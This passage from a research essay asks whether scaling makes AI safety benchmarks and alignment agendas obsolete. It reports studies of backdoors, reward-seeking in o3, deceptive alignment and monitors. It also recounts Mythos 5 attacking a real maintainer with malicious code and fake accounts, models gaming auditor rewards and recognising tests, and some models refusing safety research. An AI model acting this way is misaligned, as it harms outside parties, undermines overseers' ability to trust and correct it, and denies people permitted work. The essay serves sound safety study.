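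For calibration, the answer depended on the metric. If a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of each of its answers, 70% of them are right. Let $p(c)$ be the share of correct answers among those the model gives with confidence $c$. One common measure, the Brier score, then splits into two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

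A lower Brier score is better. A model that always assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is $0+0.24=0.24$. A model that always assigns 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score, $0.01+0.09=0.10$, because it is more accurate. The other common measure, root mean square calibration error, is the square root of the first term alone. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy across models, while root mean square calibration error had only a 20% correlation. A developer could therefore use Brier scores to present almost any improvement in accuracy as better calibration.

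### The advice to work on what scale leaves unsolved

Ren and colleagues based their advice on Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods able to use growing amounts of compute eventually overtake those designed for a fixed amount. If a benchmark captures a safety property well and its scores rise with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property. In that case, they advise safety researchers to work on problems that would persist or get worse as models improve. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, they added that if AI systems come to do most AI research, little compute may be left for safety, and it would be a mistake to use it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

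They also proposed judging a new safety technique by whether it makes safety rise with capability. If a widely used training method made larger models more resistant to jailbreaks, for example, researchers could leave that problem to ordinary development. They asked creators of new safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with capabilities, and developers to stop presenting high scores on strongly correlated benchmarks as safety progress.

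None of this implies that more capable models are safer overall. The WMDP result shows that they also contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The advice applies to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, not to tests that only check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

### Newer models had also received more safety training

A reader of the post objected that the correlations might reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers had more safety research to draw on, so a safety score could rise with capability even if capability didn't improve it. Likewise, the WMDP correlation will turn positive if future developers remove knowledge about weapons from their best models. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

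One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and ability benchmarks are used, but defended them as a "practical starting point" for deciding which problems will persist. The researcher thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same techniques, or even within one model family.

The base models have had no separate safety training, so they allow a partial check on whether such training explains the results. Their correlation was 70% on TruthfulQA and −66% on sycophancy, fairly close to the figures for chat models, so safety training cannot be the main explanation for those two results. On jailbreaks, however, the correlation was −79% among base models and −31% among chat models, which would make sense if the more capable chat models had received more effective safety training.

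Base models still improve from year to year for reasons other than size, such as better data. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a statistical analysis of benchmarks for leading models, found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main capability factor. Adjusting every score for release date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 75% to 60%. To separate the effect of scale from that of release date, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes that the same developer trained at the same time in the same way.

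### How the choice of models changes the result

Ren and colleagues acknowledged in the post that correlations can change as models improve. TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and they thought it reasonable to expect the same of sycophancy. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports an extreme case. Across eight Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, the correlation between TruthfulQA and a test of common-sense reasoning was −0.99. Among larger models from several other families, it was above +0.78. The paper interprets this as a transition at a critical size, but the two groups also differ in data and training.

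The correlations are also imprecise because the samples are small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 81% among 26 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 92%. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 33% on one test of bias and counted it as low, but its interval runs from −9% to 65%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are independent, and eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

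In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that two correlations shrank as they added models. They studied language models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks itself. Among the first seven models, those better at judging records seemed more willing to do harm, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In random draws of seven models from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge scores also fell, from 0.85 among nine models to 0.16 among 20.

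The other apparent finding was that more capable models tended to behave worse. The models made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and safe conduct was −0.44. After Wang and colleagues added 19 models, it was −0.16. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so the correlation may not have changed. Still, the new result shows that the first figure was a poor basis for a prediction.

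Differences between developers may matter more for safety than capability does. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores often differed in safety, and within single companies the correlation between capability and safe behaviour averaged only −0.14. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily agents misuse dangerous abilities, also found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular rating of chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated and least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models with higher ratings.

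### When a rising score misses the problem

A high correlation can also mean that a benchmark fails to measure the property in its name. The version of TruthfulQA with the 81% correlation is multiple choice. A model can improve at picking the true answer by learning more facts, and still tell a user something that contradicts what it has learned. Researchers have used QuALITY, a test of long-text comprehension, in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. But a model can get better at reading without becoming easier to supervise.

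Ren and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They advised moving on only if the benchmark "meaningfully captures" the property, and they conceded in the post that a highly correlated benchmark might not. They also recommended building new tests that separate honesty from accuracy. But the correlation cannot show whether a benchmark meets their condition, so a score of 81% could mean either that scale is solving the problem or that nobody has measured it yet.

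There is reason to doubt the safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance. In 79%, the main result was a pass/fail rate, which counts a minor lapse the same as a disaster. Yu and colleagues also pointed out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

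R-Judge shows how badly a headline score can mislead. Its official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. The correlation with capabilities also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of safe records correctly recognised.

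A rank correlation also ignores how much the scores change, a limitation raised in the comments on the post. If every model scores between 50% and 52%, the correlation with capability can be close to 100% even though scores barely improve with scale. One of the researchers agreed that, in such a case, targeted work could improve scores much more than scale.

### How much effort a correction takes

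The studies above compare how safe finished models are. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asked instead how much work it takes to make a model safe enough, and whether that work grows faster than the model. Earlier research does not give a single answer. Canale's survey of it includes these trends:

| Risk | Worse with scale | Better with scale | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
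| Jailbreaks | Attacks that fill the prompt with examples need fewer of them | Models trained on human feedback get harder to attack, from 2.7 to 52 billion weights | No link with size within families, from 7 to 70 billion |
| Poisoned training data | Larger models are more susceptible | – | Safeguards are fragile, with no reported trend |
| Sycophancy | Rises with size, up to 540 billion weights | – | Artificial training data is a cheap remedy |
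| Truthfulness | The largest pretrained models were the least truthful in one early study | Calibration improves | Accuracy rises, honesty does not |
| Deception and hidden behaviour | Backdoors persist most in the largest models | Less deception escapes a lie detector, if the detector is accurate | – |
| Exploiting flawed rewards | More capable agents often do it more | Larger reward models are harder to exploit | Little effect of the trained model's own size |

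A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Most of these studies compared only two to five sizes of one model. Some also measured an ability that could worsen a risk rather than the effort needed to control that risk.

Canale's measure is the alignment burden, the amount of a resource such as compute that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For each risk $r$, he modelled it as a power of the model's size $N$:

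$$B_r(N)=a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

The exponent $\alpha_r$ determines how quickly the compute needed for the correction grows with model size. Suppose a developer's compute budget for safety is proportional to model size. When the model becomes ten times larger, an exponent of 1 means the correction takes ten times as much compute, so its share of the budget stays the same. With an exponent of 0.5, it takes about 3.2 times as much, and its share falls by two thirds. With an exponent of 1.2, it takes almost 16 times as much, and its share keeps growing as models get larger. An exponent below 1 therefore means the correction takes a shrinking share of the budget, although the total compute it needs still rises unless the exponent is zero or negative.

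In a pilot study, Canale corrected four faults in Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For three of the faults, he trained a small LoRA adapter on pretrained base models, using the same recipe at every size, until the fault was rare enough. False answers on TruthfulQA had to fall to 10%, and answers expressing risky dispositions, such as a wish for power or survival, had to fall to 5%. For sycophancy, the model could agree with a user's stated opinion on at most 55% of two-choice questions. MMLU accuracy could not fall by more than two points. For the fourth fault, he planted a backdoor in chat models with up to 14 billion weights and then tried to remove it.

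He decided in advance that scaling "helps" only if the whole 99% interval for the exponent lies below 0.9.

| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent | 99% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 37% to 48%, no trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
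| Backdoor, trigger known | Almost 100% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Almost 100% | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

The sycophancy result shows that a fault can become more common with scale and still take few examples to correct, which a correlation alone would not reveal. Before correction, larger models were far more sycophantic, as Ren and colleagues had also found. But the models with 14 and 32 billion weights needed only 128 to 256 training examples to reach the target. The first run at 72 billion needed many more, which raised the exponent, but two extra runs at that size did not need as many. With those included, the exponent was 0.83, still undetermined.

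### Why the exponents may not hold for larger models

Both favourable results are based on the whole range of model sizes, and most of the advantage came from the smaller models. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion weights, the exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.63 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.59 for dispositions. At 72 billion weights, he estimated local exponents of 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions, though with wide intervals.

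He had predicted such a rise for any burden that is a sum of several power laws. For example, if $B=100N^{0.5}+N^{1.2}$, the first term dominates at $N=1$ and the local exponent is 0.51. The exponent rises to 0.89 at $N=1{,}000$ and continues towards 1.2. Someone who had studied only small models would wrongly conclude that scaling helps for large ones too.

The result for false answers also depends on the target. The largest model started at 12%, so it was already close to the 10% target before any correction. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own initial rate, the exponent was 0.57 and the verdict changed to undetermined. The exponent for dispositions barely changed. He then repeated both tests on a newer family, Qwen3, with up to 14 billion weights. Both verdicts held under his rule, but the one for dispositions depended on including the smallest model. Without that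 model, the exponent was 0.85 and the interval extended above 1.

A separate reanalysis of public data gave an exponent of 0.60 for the compute needed to make small text classifiers resist adversarial attacks. The smaller classifiers had gone through more rounds of training, which probably inflated the estimate of the compute needed to protect them and made the exponent too low.

Canale did this work alone, using 68 GPU-hours for the main runs, and published his protocol and code so others can check it. The first three tests all used questions with two possible answers, and a model may learn to pick the right letter without changing how it writes or acts. A model's answers about seeking power are also weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. Canale makes no claim about the leading models, which are much larger and mostly have a different architecture.

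The figures also leave out the effort of finding a fault, which may take more work than fixing it when the behaviour is hidden. Safety training that included the backdoor's trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

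## Alignment agendas that scale might make unnecessary

A research agenda has three parts: a problem, a favoured kind of method and a way of measuring progress. In few-shot image classification, scale displaced only the method, while the problem and the N-way K-shot test survived. Correlations and scaling exponents show how single scores and faults change as models grow. They don't show which alignment methods will go the way of episodic training, but the meta-learning case suggests four questions to ask about each:

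1. Does general training improve the result without targeted work? Ordinary classifiers roughly matched episodic methods on the same images, and passed them once engineers added data and larger networks.
2. Does the gain hold outside the training data's coverage? Often it did not. Google's network became much less accurate on aircraft and birds when researchers removed related images from JFT, its training data.
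3. Is the special method harder to scale than its rival? Engineers struggled to spread episodes across many chips. TabPFN gets its tasks from a program, scales well, and still leads on many tables.
4. Can researchers check success? Every query image had a withheld label, so anyone could measure which classifier was better.

Scale is most likely to make an alignment agenda's method unnecessary if general training helps with the same problem, the gain extends to unfamiliar cases, the specialized method scales badly, and researchers can check all of this. These conditions come only from few-shot meta-learning, so a conclusion about alignment that rests on the analogy alone is an inference.

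### Teaching models what people want

In 2019 nobody knew how to teach human values to a machine. AlphaGo Zero, one of the most impressive systems of the time, had learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. That year, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether AI could ever understand human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

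Inverse reinforcement learning was a method designed for this problem. Instead of learning from a given reward, the system observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward the person is pursuing. A common form assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If someone picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, then $\beta$ times the difference in value is about 2. The person may like tea two units more and choose less carefully ($\beta=1$), or like it one unit more and choose more carefully ($\beta=2$). We cannot tell which is true from the choices alone, so the method needs assumptions about how people make mistakes.

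Language models learned about human values from the same text they learned everything else from. Barnett (2023) argued in a forum post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this should make people more optimistic about alignment. Barnett addressed the post to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that superintelligent AI would be very hard to align.

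Barnett distinguished between an AI understanding human values, telling us openly and reliably how good any outcome is, and caring about bringing good outcomes about. MIRI's researchers never said that advanced AI would fail to understand human values, but Barnett quoted them to show that they had expected the second step to be hard as well as the third. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out most of what he cared about.

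Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually did what users meant, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. He quotes a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, conceding that they had not expected AI to get so good at language so early.

The usual reply is that "the genie knows but doesn't care", meaning that an AI could understand what people want and still not pursue it. A 2017 MIRI agenda made the same point with an analogy to evolution: people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. There is good reason to expect AI to have a similar gap between knowledge and goals. Pretraining corrects false beliefs about what people want because they lead to wrong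 predictions of what people write, but it may not correct a bad goal, which need not cause any wrong predictions.

Barnett accepted that GPT-4's answers do not show that it cares. He claimed only that one of two hard problems had turned out easier than MIRI expected. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "values" means. A survey or a language model can report what people say they value now. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew more and thought about it for longer, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check that against. The research literature is no clearer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

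For ordinary moral judgements, inverse reinforcement learning now looks much like episodic training, because general training produced usable judgements without it. People can compare those judgements with their own. Judging from how the two methods work, pretraining also seems far easier to scale than recording and interpreting people's behaviour domain by domain. It is unknown how well the judgements hold in situations nobody has written about.

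### When a model's answers and actions differ

Evidence about how models act is less encouraging. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had turned on internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

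During the real attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated person. That could have been an honest mistake, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used a simulation to replay the moment before the attack. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

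After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven tested models often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

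Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably caused by training that favours finishing the task.

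So a model can judge correctly and still act against its judgement, which supports the reply to Barnett but doesn't show that the model has some other goal of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. That would be a problem of coverage like the one in image classification, and training on more of these tasks might fix it.

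Results from 100 new simulated scenarios do not show that more capable models behave better. Across three successive OpenAI models, the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider rose from 0% (GPT-5.5) to 7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and then 32% (GPT-6 Astra). This may be partly because GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, and a more capable model can overcome these. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Among Anthropic's models, the share was 60% for Mythos 5 and 1% or less for later models. But the later models suspected far more often that they were in a test of alignment, so they may have improved or merely recognised the test.

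### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by cheating the automatic tests that check a program. A related danger is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even when its users or developers intended something else. A reward-seeker is hard to detect because it behaves as intended as long as the grader rewards the right things.

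*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two possibilities. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

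If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies break the promise, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often in the second copy, which gives a negative $\Delta$. A reward-seeker should do the opposite. The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training:

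| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In 14 coding tests where the conflict was over harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks, o3 also sided more with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, developers and European law changed comparatively little, so reinforcement learning had mainly strengthened the grader's influence.

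Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time. An earlier version, which described only one party's preferences, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that European law required a certain style, and it concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

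A simple piece of mathematics explains how such a trait can spread although nobody rewards it directly. Suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each possible response by a factor $w$, which is larger for responses with higher reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let $z$ be 1 for responses that show the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's share of responses then changes by

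$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where bars denote averages. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If half of the responses have the trait, with an average $w$ of 1.2 against 0.8 for the others, the covariance is 0.1 and the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model, where traits that correlate with reward spread even though the reward function never mentions them. A trait that no response shows cannot spread at all. The paper also tests how accurately the same equation tracks traits in small language models.

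*Physics of RL*, another toy-model study, proposes that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards is reinforced in every environment, while a trick that works in only one is reinforced only there. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough. Meta-learning depends on the same pressure, because training across many tasks favours whatever helps with all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, and tests it on several models.

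The evidence from real models is still thin. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

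Greater scale is therefore unlikely to make this work unnecessary, and more reinforcement learning may make the problem worse. Broader training data worked for image classifiers but may also fail here. If the grader is right about every new example, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. Researchers can check success only with elaborate experiments, and Højmark and colleagues saw some models recognise even these as tests.

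### Oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors

Scalable oversight includes methods that use trusted but weaker models to help people supervise stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

General progress helps here to some extent, because a better model can also be a better supervisor. But it also strengthens the supervised model, and what matters is the gap between the two. (This is an inference; Greenblatt's remark includes no explanation of why the methods did well.) Researchers can check success only on problems where people can eventually tell which answer was right, and those are the problems where they need the method least.

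The Mythos 5 experiments suggest a simple safeguard. Since the model often answered correctly when asked, developers could put the question to a separate copy before letting the first one act. But Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its task went on, so a copy that reads the same history might make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's written reasoning justified it.

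Sutton's argument about compute, which Ren and colleagues used to choose problems, can also help researchers choose methods. If methods that use growing compute do best in the long run, a good safety method should improve with compute. Episodic training on images would have failed this requirement, as would an oversight method that needs a fixed amount of expert attention for every decision. TabPFN has so far met it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, for example, have proposed a safety method that would meet it, a system whose predictions approach the correct ones as it computes for longer. Theorists can study whether such a method would be safe with unlimited resources, and experimenters can test whether real systems come close enough to that ideal.

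### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes internally, and some of their tools are also used in few-shot learning. For example, a linear probe can predict from a network's activations whether the network is processing information about its grader, much as it can predict from an embedding whether a picture shows a giraffe.

The main alternative to come from general progress is reading the model's written reasoning. This needs no special tools, but it misses things. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning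 mentioned grading.

In Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues also describe, probes showed that the model represented easily hacked environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers altered the activations to suppress its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is a much better check than a probe alone because it shows that the model uses the information.

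These results come from separate studies of individual models, so they are weak evidence on whether interpretability gets easier or harder with scale, and there are plausible arguments both ways. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to have sharper internal concepts of the user, the developer and the grader, which would be easier to find. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay from January 2025, argues that the real concepts and algorithms inside AI systems are probably messy. Safety needs a description that is right in 99.999% of cases, and such a description may be too complicated for anyone to understand. The essay concludes that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment, but is useful for diagnosis, such as comparing how much deception two training methods produce.

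To settle this, researchers would have to apply the same tools to models of several sizes trained in the same way. Until then, the safest inference is that reading a model's reasoning will replace interpretability for routine checks, but not for behaviour the model doesn't write about.

### Optimizers that form inside a model

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a danger they called learned optimization. Gradient descent searches for a network with low loss, and the network it finds might itself search for actions that serve its own goal, which happened to coincide with the intended one during training. In the worst case, which they called deceptive alignment, such a model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody will change its goal.

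Meta-learning was a natural source of examples of one learning process producing another, as in RL². The networks in such experiments were small, and this way of building agents did not become the main route to general AI. But the worry about one learning process producing another never depended on engineers deliberately training across tasks, and language models learn in context although nobody trained them on episodes.

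But learning from a prompt doesn't require a hidden goal, and the evidence for hidden goals is much weaker than the evidence for learning inside a network. Højmark and colleagues separate models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim. Their test can't distinguish the two, because both behave the same way when watched. It also doesn't show that o3 searches for actions the way Hubinger and colleagues described.

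Scale offers no rival solution to this problem, and success is very hard to check because a deceptive model would pass the tests. Researchers have instead changed their methods. Hubinger now leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, partly with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study the fault. Apollo Research made a similar change. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a shift in focus from testing current models for scheming to studying how trends such as longer reinforcement learning tasks will shape future models, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

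### How much is already solved?

Some researchers think general progress has already removed most of the danger. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and the safety organisation FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that he had quit his job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

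Garriga-Alonso gives two main reasons. The first, which Barnett had argued earlier, is that pretraining on human text gives models a good understanding of human values. The second is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. New models need enormous investment, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth.

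Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but says they are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Hubinger likewise thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He also thinks the risk depends heavily on effort, and has written that political will, international coordination and large investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.

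Both sides accept that current models understand people well and that learning from failures has worked so far. They disagree about whether this will continue when models can do things that people cannot check. Evidence from current models cannot settle this question about coverage.

The experience with Mythos 5 gives each side some support. The failure came to light without causing real-world harm, and Anthropic's later models attacked far less in the simulated scenarios, which is how learning from mistakes should work. But the later models also recognised tests more often, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is real, and developers can't learn from failures they no longer detect.

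### If AI systems do the alignment research

An agenda could also become obsolete if AI systems take over the research. The problem would remain, but human specialists would no longer work on it, and a method that took them years to develop might take a large team of AI agents a few days.

How well AI can do alignment research probably depends on how easily people can check the results. Much of this research is ordinary experimental science, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at experimental science. Other parts are closer to philosophy or forecasting, such as deciding whether a safety argument will still hold for a system far more capable than any that exists. Experiments and proofs settle few of these questions. Even when people can verify a flaw that an AI system points out, they cannot easily verify that it has found every flaw.

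Capabilities research has clearer measures of success, such as training speed, benchmark scores and revenue, so AI may automate it sooner than alignment research. That would leave less time to solve the remaining problems. Capabilities researchers can also usually recover from a failed experiment, while a serious enough alignment failure might be permanent.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), which describes an experiment at Anthropic, shows both the promise and the difficulty of training a model to investigate other models for concerning behaviour. Rosu and Wang first rewarded Haiku 4.5, a small model, for how concerning its findings looked, and then for finding a behaviour they had planted in the other model's instructions. The model gamed both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or reporting conclusions it had not established.

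Training worked once a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases were harmless. The small auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. But it had exploited the first two rewards, even though Rosu and Wang knew what they had planted and so had something close to an answer key. Such gaming would be harder to notice in research on questions without known answers.

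AI models used as researchers would also have to be willing to do the work honestly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models, both made by Anthropic, often refused to take part in such research.

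*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues against waiting for automated researchers to solve safety, because a pause between their arrival and the wide use of powerful agents is unlikely, and so is a single insight that solves the problem. Even in aviation, where safety was always a matter of life and death, it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100. The essay recommends spending a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute on safety throughout, instead of planning to solve safety first and deploy later.

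### Where the comparison with meta-learning fails

Researchers in few-shot classification agreed on the correct labels, such as whether a photograph showed a teapot, so they could all see that pretraining had outperformed meta-learning. For many alignment problems, researchers have only a proxy for what they want, such as human approval or a grader's score. Training a model on more data may improve its results on the proxy without bringing it closer to the real aim.

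A classifier trained on miniImageNet also had no concept of a benchmark or of the people who ran it, so it could not behave differently when they were absent, as current models can. When Højmark and colleagues set the grader's wishes against the users', GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. A good result from such a model might reflect good intentions or a good guess about the experiment. More scale makes these two explanations harder to tell apart because it improves the model's ability to recognise tests.

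Another difference is that the few-shot tasks stayed the same while the networks grew. Telling five kinds of bird apart was no harder for a network with a billion weights than for one with a million. But supervising a model gets harder as the model becomes more capable, so alignment methods have to improve just to work as well as they do now.

A wrong forecast could also do more harm in alignment than in meta-learning. If meta-learning researchers had given up too early, image classifiers would have improved a little more slowly. Alignment researchers who abandon a method because they expect scale to replace it may learn they were wrong only after companies have deployed the systems that needed it.

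A forecast for alignment depends on which area of meta-learning it takes as its model. Few-shot image classification is a tempting choice because scale won so clearly there. But meta-learning still leads on many tabular datasets, and learned optimizers lost ground mainly to Muon, an optimizer designed by hand.
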